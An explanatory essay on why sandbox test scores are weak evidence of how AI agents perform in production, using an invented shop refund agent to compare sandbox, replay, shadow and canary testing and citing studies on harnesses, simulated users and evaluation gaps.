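# Why sandbox results are weak evidence of production competence: simulation fidelity, shadow execution and canary deployment

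## Sandbox, replay, shadow and canary: the four kinds of test

Software teams usually introduce a new system in stages. They try it somewhere harmless first, then move it closer to real conditions, and keep a way to return to the old system. The live setting, which engineers call production, has real users, real data and consequences that outlast the test. Many of the systems now tested this way are AI agents. An agent consists of a language model and a harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. Because an agent can write to databases and spend money as well as answer questions, its testers have to decide which of its actions should take effect.

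A sandbox is a test environment designed to keep the system's actions from affecting anything outside it. Replay means running the new system on recorded production cases. In shadow execution, the system works on live inputs while the team withholds its outputs and actions. In a canary deployment, the system acts on a small share of live work for a limited time, and the team compares it with a control group. How well a good sandbox result predicts later work in production depends on what each of these tests contains.

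### One request, four tests

Suppose an online shop is considering an AI agent to handle refund requests. The example and its figures are invented. The agent reads a customer's message, looks up the order and the delivery record, checks both against the shop's refund rules, and then pays the refund, declines it or passes the case to a member of staff. Its harness gives it three tools, which read the order database, send messages and issue refunds through the payment provider. The shop's staff currently do this work, so they are the incumbent and the agent is the candidate.

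The example is an ordinary refund request. A customer paid 48 euros (an invented figure) for a kettle that arrived with a cracked base, and she wants her money back. The shop refunds damaged goods if the customer sends a photograph, but she has not sent one.

In the sandbox, a second language model, called the simulated user, plays the customer from a short brief written by the test's author. The brief says that the kettle is cracked and that the customer is impatient and has a photograph but will not offer it unasked. The order sits in a copy of the shop's database. When the agent calls the payment tool, a stand-in reports success and enters the refund in the copy. A grader then decides whether the attempt succeeded. Graders can be tests, rules, models or people; this one is a script that checks whether the agent asked for the photograph before paying and whether the copy shows one refund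 of the right amount. Afterwards the team resets the database and can rerun the case as often as it likes.

In a replay test, the team uses a saved exchange, such as one from last spring in which a real customer wrote to the shop about a cracked kettle. The team cuts the record just before the staff member's first reply and has the agent write that reply instead. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the same procedure for ChatGPT, which removes the older model's response from recent conversations and has the candidate model generate a new one. If the shop's agent asks for a photograph, as the staff member did, the team can easily compare the two replies. If it asks for the kettle's serial number, the record has no answer because nobody asked the customer for it.

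Tools raise a similar difficulty, because the order database has changed since the spring. For coding agents, OpenAI had another language model simulate the tools, so the candidate's calls never reached live systems. That model could use the original run, the code repository as it stood at the time, a store of past tool calls with their responses, and some read-only connections.

Shadow execution tests the agent on live messages while staff continue to handle them. When a customer writes about a cracked kettle, a member of staff handles the message as usual and the agent receives a copy. The agent reads the live order database, drafts a reply and calls the payment tool, but the harness records that call without forwarding it. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter on releasing software changes, calls this copying of traffic "teeing". The production system answers the users, while the system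 under test processes the copy and discards its responses. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes shadow execution for high-risk uses on clinical and research platforms, where a language model would run beside the existing workflow and staff would at first record its outputs without acting on them. In the shop, the customer's next message is real, but she is answering the member of staff. If the agent asked a different question, her message doesn't show how she would have answered it.

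In the canary, the agent issues real refunds. Google defines canarying as putting a change into only part of a service for a limited time and evaluating how it does there. The shop sends the agent 2 per cent of new requests for four weeks (both figures invented), and the staff handle the rest as the control group. The kettle request is in the 2 per cent. The agent asks for the photograph, the customer sends it, 48 euros go back to her card, and the live order record changes permanently. Besides the share of traffic, *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lists permissions, workload and execution scope as things a team can limit, so the shop could let the agent refund only up to 50 euros (also an invented figure), or only for damaged goods.

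| What is real? | Sandbox | Replay | Shadow execution | Canary deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | No: invented customer and request | Yes, but recorded | Yes, live | Yes, live |
| System state | No: copied database | Partly: rebuilt from records | Yes, but without the changes the agent would have made | Yes, including the agent's changes |
| The other party's reactions | No: a simulated user reacts | Real up to the cut, then none | Real, but to the staff member | Real, and to the agent |
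| Consequences | None intended outside the test | None intended | None intended | Real, within set limits |
| Judgement of success | A grader applies criteria written for the test | A grader, or comparison with the recorded decision | Comparison with the staff member's decision, or a reviewer | What then happens to the money and the customer, plus a grader |

The row on the other party's reactions does not follow the order of the columns. The sandbox and the canary are closed-loop tests, meaning that the agent's actions change what it sees next. Replay and shadow execution, in the form described here, are open-loop, so the agent's next input either stays the same whatever the agent writes or never comes.

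Even in the canary, real events only partly show whether the agent succeeded. The shop learns of some mistakes when a customer complains or asks her bank to step in. But a customer whom the agent paid by mistake has little reason to report it, so someone still has to check a sample of the paid cases.

Teams also combine these kinds of test. A sandbox test can start with a real recorded message and continue with a simulated user. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* suggests that splitting live traffic may be enough for an agent that only reads and summarises, whereas an agent that can alter records may be better off in shadow mode or in an "approval-gated" mode. In the approval-gated mode, the refund agent would prepare the payment and a member of staff would release it. The payment and the customer's reaction would be real, but the customer would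 be reacting to a decision that the agent drafted and a person approved. Neither the shadow column nor the canary column describes this test, so filling in the table's five rows for it is more useful than choosing a name.

### Competence, capability, propensity and authority

The shop wants to know about production competence, meaning how reliably a system does its job in production, within its limits and at acceptable cost. For the refund agent, this means how many requests it settles correctly, how often it breaks the refund rules, and what each case costs in computing and staff time. Competence is a property of the model, the harness and the job together, so the same model may be more or less competent in a shop with different rules and customers.

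Capability is a narrower term for what a system can do at its best. Suppose the agent examines a doctored photograph twenty times and spots the forgery once. It has the capability, but the shop would have lost money on the other nineteen attempts.

Propensity is what a system tends to do. An agent may apply the rules perfectly in a calm exchange and still pay whenever a customer gets angry, even though it is able to refuse. OpenAI makes the same distinction, saying that before a release a laboratory should know how a model will probably behave in real use as well as what it is capable of. Production competence depends on capability, propensity and some things that neither covers, such as the price of a run or an order record that somebody filled in wrongly.

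Operational authority is the set of actions a system may take in production without prior approval. The shop grants it and can take it back without changing a line of the agent's code. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, survey AI systems that help to keep online services running, and sort them into five levels by the strongest thing each system does without a new human decision. Carried over to the shop, the levels look roughly like this:

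- An offline analytic scores incoming requests for likely fraud, and staff do everything else.
- A copilot summarises the case and recommends an answer, while staff choose the evidence and act.
- A read-only investigator looks up orders and tracking data on its own initiative but changes nothing.
- A supervised operator prepares the refund and pays once a person has approved it.
- A bounded closed loop pays by itself, within limits that people set in advance.

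The survey reserves its top level for reversible actions. Payments fit that level poorly because a shop that has paid the wrong person may struggle to get the money back.

These levels describe how much authority a system has, not how skilled it is. Zhao and colleagues point out that a system with read-only access can produce a sophisticated diagnosis, and that a simple controller with no general ability to diagnose can carry out one pre-approved recovery action. In the shop, a ten-line script that refunds every parcel the courier reports lost would have more authority than a very able agent in shadow execution, which is not allowed to pay anyone.

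### A/B tests and staging environments

An A/B test splits users between versions to find out which is better. A canary splits users in the same way, and Google describes canarying as "effectively an A/B testing process". *Canary Release* (2014), an article on the technique, distinguishes the two. It says a canary is for detecting problems and regressions, while an A/B test is for testing a hypothesis using variant implementations. The disagreement is mostly about emphasis, since Google is describing the method of comparison and the article is describing the purpose.

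At the shop, the canary tests whether the agent does damage that the staff would not have done. If it passes, an A/B test might measure whether customers are happier when the agent apologises first or pays first, with both versions already judged safe to run. *Canary Release* adds that an A/B test can need days to gather enough data, while a canary should finish in minutes or hours. That holds for a web page that either loads or fails, but a disputed refund may take weeks to surface. The refund agent's canary therefore loses most of its speed advantage and differs from an A/B test mainly in purpose.

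A staging environment, also called pre-production, is a close copy of production in which a team runs a release before any user has access to it. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026), a paper on platforms that serve language models to agents, contrasts staging with live operation. In staging, the team deploys the candidate version end to end on the release build, with real agents, models and tools, and runs benchmark workloads on it. After deployment, live traffic becomes the benchmark. In the terms of the table, staging is a sandbox with an unusually faithful system state. The shop could run the finished agent there against a full copy of its order system, with no customer waiting for a reply.

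### Where the words come from

The term "sandbox" came to testing from the playground via computer security. *A systematic analysis of the science of sandboxing*, a review of research from five security and operating-systems conferences, found 101 papers that might be about sandboxes. Of these, 49 used the word and only 14 defined it clearly enough to classify. Some definitions stressed isolation and others the enforcement of rules. The review combined them by defining a sandbox as an encapsulation mechanism that imposes a security policy on software components. It credits Robert Wahbe with popularising the term, although it was in use by 1990. Giving each distrusted program module its own address space contains its faults, but slows down modules that are closely linked. In *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation*, Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues (1993) instead placed the distrusted module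 in a logically separate part of a shared address space and modified its compiled code.

The review uses the term "encapsulation" rather than "isolation" because components in a sandbox often have to work with something outside it to be useful.

The term "canary" comes from coal mining. Miners carried caged canaries underground because toxic gas overcame the birds, which are smaller and breathe faster, before it overcame people. In a canary deployment, the small share of customers who get the new version are the first to encounter its faults.

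### Two hard cases

Suppose the refund agent's sandbox has invented customers, a copied database and a dummy payment tool, but also a working internet connection, because the agent has to check parcels on a courier's public tracking page. It still counts as a sandbox because the designers intend the agent's actions to stay inside, encapsulation allows some traffic across the boundary, and reading a tracking page changes almost nothing outside. The connection becomes a problem if it also lets the agent change things outside the sandbox. The agent might, for example, send a message to a made-up address that belongs to a real person. Google gives a worse example from ordinary load testing, in which artificial traffic on a billing system could trigger calls to credit card providers and lead them to charge actual customers.

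A test of that sort is meant to be a sandbox but has production consequences. The label describes the designers' intent, so confirming the table's entry for consequences requires a separate check of which outside systems the agent can reach and whether it can change anything there. The team can block the dangerous paths, but then, as Google notes, the test no longer covers them.

The other hard case concerns a shadow system. The agent receives a copy of every live request and makes six database queries for each, while a member of staff makes two (both figures are invented). On a busy morning the database slows down, the staff's screens hang, and customers wait longer. This is still shadow execution, because the team withheld everything the agent produced, but it affected real people through the database that the agent and staff share.

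The extra load also skews the comparison, because it makes the staff look slower than they are. Sharing can also make a system look faster than it is. Google warns that if the two systems use one cache (a store of recently fetched data), the copied traffic inflates the proportion of requests served from it, which invalidates the speed measurements for the system under test. The shop can remove the load by pointing the agent at a replica, a second database that follows the live one. But a replica can lag behind the real system state, so the agent may see an order as unrefunded seconds after a member of staff has refunded it.

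## The argument that a sandbox score is weak evidence

The refund agent has finished its sandbox tests and settled 88 per cent of the cases correctly. (All figures about the shop in this section are invented.) The team would like to conclude that the agent will settle about 88 per cent of real requests. The argument against that conclusion has three premises:

1. A score describes one model in one harness, on one case mix (the proportions in which different kinds of task occur), in one environment, with one grader.
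2. Production differs from the sandbox in ways that affect success.
3. The sandbox cannot show how large that effect is, or whether it raises or lowers success.

So the score alone is weak evidence of production competence. The argument does not show whether 88 per cent is too high or too low. Premise 3 is also much weaker for a team that has compared many earlier sandbox results with what later happened in production, because that team knows something about the effect.

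### One model, two scores

A result from September 2026 illustrates premise 1. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same set of games in two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent in one harness and 99.9 per cent in the other.

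The harnesses differ in what the model can remember. In the "Standard" harness, Astra writes notes as it plays and carries forward only those it chooses to keep. The "Provider Adapter" harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so the model can reuse earlier work.

The two headline scores also come from different reasoning-effort settings, but that explains little of the difference. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the Standard harness and 98.6 per cent in the Provider Adapter. With effort set to "none", it scored 35.2 and 96.7 per cent respectively. Within the Standard harness, scores ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent depending on the effort setting.

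Both scores are valid. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models through the same minimal interface, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with the memory features its provider designed. But a score can mislead when people quote it without naming the harness. A widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9 per cent against 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, although only Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. TNW pointed this out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* and admitted that it had made the same comparison in its launch coverage.

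The harness affects scores on office work too. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collected 94 tasks from seven companies that use AI agents. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64.41 out of 100 in the agent product Claude Code and 53.45 in Codex. Scores varied by field as well, with averages ranging from 62.0 in technology research to 30.0 in human resources. The overall score weights six occupational fields equally, but a recruitment firm would need a very different weighting. Several of the companies also raised their quality standards during the evaluation, so the same work could earn a lower mark later.

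Small details of a sandbox can decide whether a model passes a task. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) describes a sandbox much like the refund shop, in which AI models act as customer support agents for an invented online retailer of computer parts. In one task, a customer asks about graphics cards from "Vortex Labs", which the database spells "VortexLabs". Several models searched for the name with the space, found nothing and told the customer that the shop did not carry the cards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified the empty result as odd and searched another way. In a shop whose search function ignores spaces, all the models would have found the cards. The best model in the study, tested in December 2025, failed about 40 per cent of 150 tasks, and that figure depends on many such small details.

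### Splitting the gap in two

Production can change an agent's success rate by changing how often each type of case comes up, or by changing how well the agent does on cases of the same type. A short formula separates the two. For each task type *i*, let pᵢ be its share of the sandbox cases and qᵢ its share of production cases. Let sᵢ be the agent's success rate on that type in the sandbox and rᵢ its success rate on it in production. Then:

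production success − sandbox success = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) × sᵢ + Σ qᵢ × (rᵢ − sᵢ)

The first sum is the effect of the case mix. The second is the effect of doing better or worse on like cases.

Suppose 80 per cent of the shop's sandbox cases are routine and the rest are hard, and the agent settles 95 per cent of the routine cases and 60 per cent of the hard ones. In production, half of the requests are hard, because customers with simple problems use the returns form on the website instead of writing in. The agent also settles only 45 per cent of the real hard cases, compared with 60 per cent of the invented ones.

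| Invented example | Routine cases: share and success | Hard cases: share and success | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | 80% at 95% | 20% at 60% | 88% |
| Production case mix, sandbox success rates | 50% at 95% | 50% at 60% | 77.5% |
| Production | 50% at 95% | 50% at 45% | 70% |

The change in case mix accounts for 10.5 of the 18 points lost, and the worse results on hard cases account for 7.5. This split depends on the order of the steps. If the team first lowers the success rate on hard cases and then changes the mix, the worse results account for 3 points and the mix for 15. The two splits differ by 4.5 points because hard cases became both more common and harder. Neither order is wrong, so a team comparing gaps between agents has to use the same order each time.

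Demographers and economists have used such splits for decades. In 1955, Evelyn Kitagawa published one for differences between two rates. In 1973, Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each published a regression-based version, which economists use to study pay gaps. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) shows that the two approaches have the same aim but coincide only in special circumstances. The formula above follows Kitagawa's approach. In machine learning, *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) connects these methods to the task of explaining why a model does worse on new data.

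The formula also shows how much of premise 3 a team can work around. The shop knows from its records what customers write in about. If the sandbox results are broken down by task type, the team can reweight them to the production mix and calculate the first sum before the agent serves any customers. If 95 per cent of production cases were routine, the reweighted figure would rise from 88 to about 93 per cent. But the second sum contains rᵢ, the agent's success in production, which sandbox runs cannot measure.

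Reweighting also fails for types of case that the sandbox left out. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) examines this problem in prediction models. One model, trained on data from West Virginia to predict whether people had a job, was right 70 per cent of the time there and 61 per cent of the time in Maryland. Like can only be compared with like for kinds of people common in both states, so Cai and colleagues split the drop in accuracy into three parts: hard but familiar cases becoming more frequent, worse results on cases common to both places, and poor results on cases that were rare or absent in the original data. Each part calls for a different remedy. If the first is large, reweighting the old data may be enough, but the last requires new data about the missing cases.

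The shop can at least calculate how much missing cases could affect the agent's overall rate. Suppose one production request in ten comes from a gift recipient, and the sandbox had no such requests. If the agent settles 77.5 per cent of the other requests, its overall rate will be between about 70 per cent, if it gets every gift request wrong, and about 80 per cent, if it gets them all right.

The result also depends on how finely the team sorts its cases. "Hard" might cover both missing parcels and doctored photographs. If the agent does worse on doctored photographs and production has more of them than the sandbox, its success rate on "hard" cases will fall even though it handles each kind of case as well as it did in the sandbox. The formula will then count a change in the mix as worse performance.

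Some differences between sandbox and production apply to every type of task. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* notes that a candidate can pass a benchmark and still fail under production load or interact unexpectedly with its tools. Deploying the agent may also change the mix of cases. If customers discover that it pays faster than the staff did, people with doubtful claims have more reason to write in. The evidence for premise 2 is largely empirical, and researchers have measured such gaps for simulated users, graders and tests that a model can recognise as tests.

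### Equal scores, different systems

A team can use a standard discount to account for the unknown second sum only if agents with similar sandbox scores lose similar amounts in production. For example, if last year's agent did 10 points worse in production than in the sandbox, the team might take 10 points off this year's score.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, give a reason to doubt that test scores show production competence. They call a machine-learning pipeline, the procedure that turns data into a finished model, underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on test data from the same source as the training data. The models may have learned different things, but the test cannot distinguish them, and arbitrary choices during training determine which one the developers get.

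Underspecification differs from the more familiar problem of misleading training data. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin lesion classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. Any model that did well on those pictures would tend to rely on the marks too. With underspecification, models trained by the same procedure have different faults, so knowing one model's faults does not reveal the next one's.

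The paper's simplest example is a standard model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is how long a person stays infectious. Suppose one invented disease has a β of 0.3 a day and people are infectious for 10 days, while another has a β of 0.7 a day and people are infectious for 2 days. Both grow at 0.2 a day, so even very precise early case counts could not tell them apart. But in this model about 30 per cent of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic and about 5 per cent at the peak of the second.

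The same thing happens in much larger models. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random numbers used in training. Their accuracy on ordinary test images was almost identical, averaging 75.9 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Similarly, the performance of ten models for detecting eye disease, which differed only in their random starting values, varied more on images from a type of camera that was missing from their training data.

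In a third experiment, they built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure from genetic data, all about equally good for the mainly British population they were trained on. The team then ranked the predictors twice, by their results on British test data and by their results on non-British test data. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was only 0.135.

These experiments used stress tests rather than real deployments, and the models were prediction models from 2020 rather than agents. But a refund agent could have the same problem. Suppose that in every sandbox case where the customer holds back the photograph, the brief also describes her as impatient. One agent has learned to ask for a photograph whenever it is missing, and another has learned to ask when the customer sounds impatient. They behave identically in every sandbox case, and both score 88 per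 cent. But when a polite customer writes in without a photograph, the second agent gives her a refund without asking for one.

Once somebody thinks of the polite customer, the team can add her to the sandbox, and D'Amour and colleagues recommend this sort of targeted test for any behaviour the application requires. Such tests can't cover the differences that nobody has thought of. Premise 3 is therefore stronger than the claim that the shop hasn't yet measured its gap. Even a gap measured carefully for one agent may be wrong for another with the same score.

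### How weak is weak?

A result is weak evidence for a claim if it would turn up almost as often when the claim is false. The usual measure of strength is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the result if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way, and a large ratio means it is strong evidence for the claim.

To apply this, the shop has to say what it would count as competent, for instance an agent that settles at least 85 per cent of live requests within the refund rules. It also needs a pass mark for the sandbox. Suppose that 90 per cent of competent agents pass and so do 60 per cent of incompetent ones, and that before the test the team gives its agent a 30 per cent chance of being competent. It is easiest to see what follows by imagining 1,000 such agents:

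| Invented example | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Not competent | 420 | 280 | 700 |
| Total | 690 | 310 | 1,000 |

Of the 690 agents that pass, 270 are competent, so a pass raises the team's estimate that an agent is competent from 30 to 39 per cent. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, because 90 per cent of competent agents pass and so do 60 per cent of incompetent ones. Of the 310 that fail, only 30 are competent, so a failure lowers the estimate to about 10 per cent. A failure changes the estimate much more than a pass does, because an incompetent agent is four times as likely to fail as a competent one.

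Running more cases of the same kind only makes the estimate of the agent's sandbox success rate more precise. An 88 per cent score is accurate to within about 2 points either way with 1,000 cases, and to within about 0.6 with 10,000. In the worked example, the production rate is 18 points lower however many cases the team runs. An incompetent agent that passes because the simulated customers are too easy will still pass if the team adds more customers like them.

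A pass would be much stronger evidence if the sandbox passed only 5 per cent of incompetent agents and still passed 90 per cent of competent ones. The likelihood ratio would then be 18, and a pass would raise the estimate from 30 to about 89 per cent. But the team cannot find out from the sandbox which kind of sandbox it has, because measuring the proportion of incompetent agents that pass requires agents whose production record the team already knows.

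The three premises establish that the likelihood ratio is unknown, not that it is low. Some sandboxes may be excellent predictors without anyone having checked. The difference matters little for the shop's decision, because a team that cannot rule out a ratio of 1.5 has no good reason to hand over the payment tool based on a sandbox pass.

Failures are stronger evidence than passes when the test is easier than the job, as it is here, because competent agents nearly always pass. A harder sandbox could reverse this. If half of the competent agents failed it, along with 95 per cent of the incompetent ones, a pass would raise the estimate from 30 to about 81 per cent, while a failure would lower it only to about 18 per cent.

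*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) describes the same asymmetry in tests of benchmarks rather than agents. A simple way to check a leaderboard is to hold back some of the benchmark's scenarios and see whether the ranking stays the same on them. In the paper's words, "passes are uninformative, failures are damning". The held-back scenarios closely resemble the others, so a ranking that changes even on these is in serious doubt, while one that stays the same has gained very little support.

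### What if the shop only needs a ranking?

Defenders of sandbox testing can reply to premise 3 that the shop only needs to know which of several agents is best, not the exact success rate of the one it picks. If production lowers every agent's success rate by about the same amount, their ranking stays the same and the shop can still choose correctly.

There is good evidence that this often works. Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026), in *OWE-Bench*, gave 14 models a set of long engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database. The models could test their work on provided cases, but their final scores came from hidden ones. On the 21 tasks that allowed both measurements, the models' work scored 18 points higher on the provided cases than on the hidden ones. Yet both sets of cases ranked the models in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.96.

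That correlation covers models with overall scores from 1.1 to 54.6 per cent. The correlation of 0.135 that D'Amour and colleagues found was among predictors that were almost equal on the original test. A shop choosing between two agents with sandbox scores of 86 and 88 per cent is closer to the second situation.

Even across that wide range, Gemini 4 Argon was an exception. It scored 35 points higher on the provided cases than on the hidden ones, about twice the typical gap, and would have ranked fifth instead of eighth if only the provided cases had counted. The ranking was least reliable on tasks where the gap was largest. In one of them, which asked for a way to detect faults in unfamiliar machines, every attempt scored perfectly on the provided data, so those scores could not be used to rank them. Among software attempts, one in seven passed every provided check but scored zero on the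 hidden workloads.

The time limit also affected the ranking. With an eighth of the normal time or less, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by 5 to 7 points, but with the full time Fable led by 10. If the shop's customers expect an answer within a minute, the shop may choose the wrong agent by relying on a sandbox that allows ten minutes.

Cole and colleagues call the 18-point difference a "deployment gap", but the hidden cases were still test cases with an automatic grader. Moving to real use could change the rankings further. Patel and colleagues report a competition in which 149 teams built agents for industrial maintenance. The rank correlation between the public leaderboard and a hidden evaluation was 0.69 for the 20 teams compared on planning and −0.13 for the 13 compared on execution. The execution figure is only suggestive, because with so few teams the true value could plausibly lie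 anywhere from −0.64 to 0.45.

The objection is therefore right where the agents differ widely and the sandbox covers what production will require. In those cases, a sandbox is a reasonable way to draw up a shortlist. But its scores are still weak evidence of production competence, which depends on how well an agent performs rather than how it ranks. The best of three agents may still pay too many false claims. A ranking of agents also leaves out the staff, who are the shop's real alternative. Testing the staff in the sandbox would not settle how they compare with the agents in production, because the staff have years of practice with real customers and their performance may drop much less outside the sandbox.

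### Screening out bad agents

A sandbox can also be useful for removing incompetent agents before they reach customers, even if passing it doesn't show that an agent is competent. In the invented example, it removes 280 of the 700 incompetent agents and only 30 of the 300 competent ones.

This reasoning implicitly assumes that production is rarely easier than the sandbox, so an agent that fails in the sandbox would fail in production too. That assumption fills part of the gap identified in premise 3. It is often plausible. For example, an agent that cannot find an order in a tidy copy of the database will probably not find it in the live one.

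But the failure may come from the test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company was puzzled by the low scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics. The two settings retained the model's reasoning and condensed long conversations, the same features that later distinguished Astra's two scores. A team that rejected Sol because of its original score would have been rejecting a combination of model and harness that it might never have used. Cole and colleagues also warn that low scores on their benchmark partly reflect how they chose the tasks, because they dropped those on which a leading agent was already doing well.

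The conclusion holds fully for passing scores, but not for failing scores when the team has checked that the sandbox is no harder than the job. Checking this usually means reading what the agent did, because a failure can come from the agent or from the simulated user. The agent may have looked up the wrong order, or the simulated user may have forgotten that she had the photograph it asked for.

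### Dangers that nobody can try live

Some tests would be reckless in production. The shop will not let a fraud ring attack its live payment system to test the agent. The harm can also be permanent because, as *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* points out, restoring an agent's earlier configuration does not undo its effects on the outside world. A sandbox may be the only place to test for such dangers.

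This is true, but it contradicts none of the premises. The shop's lack of an acceptable way to get other evidence does not make the test a better predictor. Real fraudsters will still behave differently from simulated ones, and the team will still not know by how much.

The objection does show that the argument doesn't require a sandbox to copy production as closely as possible in every case. If doctored photographs arrive about once a month, a four-week canary may contain one or none, but in a sandbox the team can show the agent 500 of them in an afternoon. That case mix is very unlike production, which does no harm as long as the team reads the result for doctored photographs separately and keeps it out of the overall average. For rare dangers like this, the shop may learn more from the sandbox than from a short live trial.

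If the shop cannot get stronger evidence, it can rely less on the evidence it has. A daily refund limit enforced by the payment system works even if the agent resists fraud less well than it did in the sandbox. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* proposes treating such limits as conditions that no task score can offset, and enforcing the critical ones with fixed rules such as tool permissions and spending ceilings. If the shop caps refunds at 500 euros a day (an invented figure), a successful attack can still cost it up to 500 euros a day until somebody notices.

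## Measured differences: simulated users, graders and recognisable tests

In the shop's sandbox, a language model plays the customer, a script marks the agent's work, and the agent may be able to tell that it is being tested. Researchers have studied these features by putting people in the simulated customer's place, asking experienced programmers to re-mark work that a script had passed, and checking how easily a model can tell a test from real use.

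### People in place of the simulated customer

Two teams each ran the customer experiment with τ-bench, a benchmark built much like the refund sandbox. Its agent handles customer service for an online shop or an airline, and a script checks whether the database ends up in the correct state.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues changed only the customer and kept the agent, tasks and script the same. They recruited 451 people in the United States through an online platform for paid research participants to play the customers in 165 tasks. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks, chatting with an agent that ran on GPT-5.2. The same agent then served 31 simulated users.

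The agent succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with human users. It did better with most of the general-purpose language models that simulated users, succeeding up to 77.8 per cent of the time. Zhou and colleagues say that simulated users put the agent in "easy mode".

The transcripts suggest why. In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. The person playing her typed only a name and postcode, ran into a login error, and later wasn't sure which order it was. The conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote full sentences, confirmed the order number, named the refund method it wanted, and finished in three turns. In an airline task, the agent pulled up the wrong booking. The person just repeated that it was the wrong one. GPT-4o apologised, asked for help finding the right booking, and told the agent to add three bags to the one the agent had found.

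The same tendencies appear across all the conversations. Of the messages people wrote, 29 per cent were three words or fewer, against 1 per cent of GPT-4o's. Polite phrases appeared in 15.3 per cent of people's messages, against 49 per cent of GPT-4o's. So the agent in the sandbox rarely has to deal with a curt, vague or cross customer.

### What the similarity index measures

Zhou and colleagues combine such comparisons into a User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100 and averages six scores. Four of them cover how the customer talks: style, how much information comes at once, requests for clarification, and reactions when things go wrong. These scores rest on simple counts. If a count is M for the simulated user and H for people, then

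similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

Equal counts score 100. GPT-4o's politeness scores about 48 by this formula, and its short messages score about 7.

The fifth score compares a language model's ratings of the conversations with the survey answers people gave about the agent after each one. The score falls as the two diverge.

The sixth uses expected calibration error, or ECE, which compares how often the agent succeeds with each kind of customer. Zhou and colleagues sort the tasks into five bands of difficulty, based on the agent's average success across all the simulated users. For each band *b* they take the difference between the two success rates, ignore its sign, and weight it by the band's share of the tasks:

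ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |simulated success_b − human success_b|

In an invented example, half of the refund cases are easy and half are hard. On the easy cases, the agent succeeds 95 per cent of the time with simulated customers and 85 per cent with people. On the hard cases, it succeeds 40 per cent of the time with simulated customers and 50 per cent with people. Its overall success rate is 67.5 per cent in both settings, but the ECE is 0.10 because it averages the size of the gaps and ignores their direction. The ECE alone therefore doesn't show whether the simulation overstates the agent's success.

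The simulated user with the highest index was DeepSeek-V3.1, at 76.0. People scored 92.7 when the researchers compared one group with another.

| Part of the index | DeepSeek-V3.1 | People compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Style | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| Amount of information at once | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| Clarification | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| Reaction to problems | 87.6 | 93.5 |
| Ratings of the agent | 74.3 | 97.4 |
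| Agent's success, as 100 × (1 − ECE) | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| User-Sim Index | 76.0 | 92.7 |

Most of the shortfall is in style and ratings. On the agent's success rate, DeepSeek is nearly as close to people as people are to each other. Two groups of people have an ECE of 0.081 when compared with each other, partly by chance, because each group tried each task only once. An ECE of 0.1 in this study is therefore much less alarming than it would be if the best possible value were zero.

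A high index also doesn't guarantee a good estimate of the agent's success. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 60.3 because it talks so unlike a customer, yet its ECE was 0.081, the same as for people. GPT-5.1 scored 73.5, but its ECE was 0.172. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would therefore have given a shop a better estimate of how often its agent succeeds, despite being the less lifelike customer. For reasons like this, Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting the parts of the index separately.

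*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a fault that similarity checks can miss. In its experiment, a simulated user was altered to give one chosen agent more favourable feedback. This changed the agents' scores and ranking, but none of three existing sets of checks detected the alteration. A simulated customer with this bias could sound natural and still lead the shop to buy the wrong agent.

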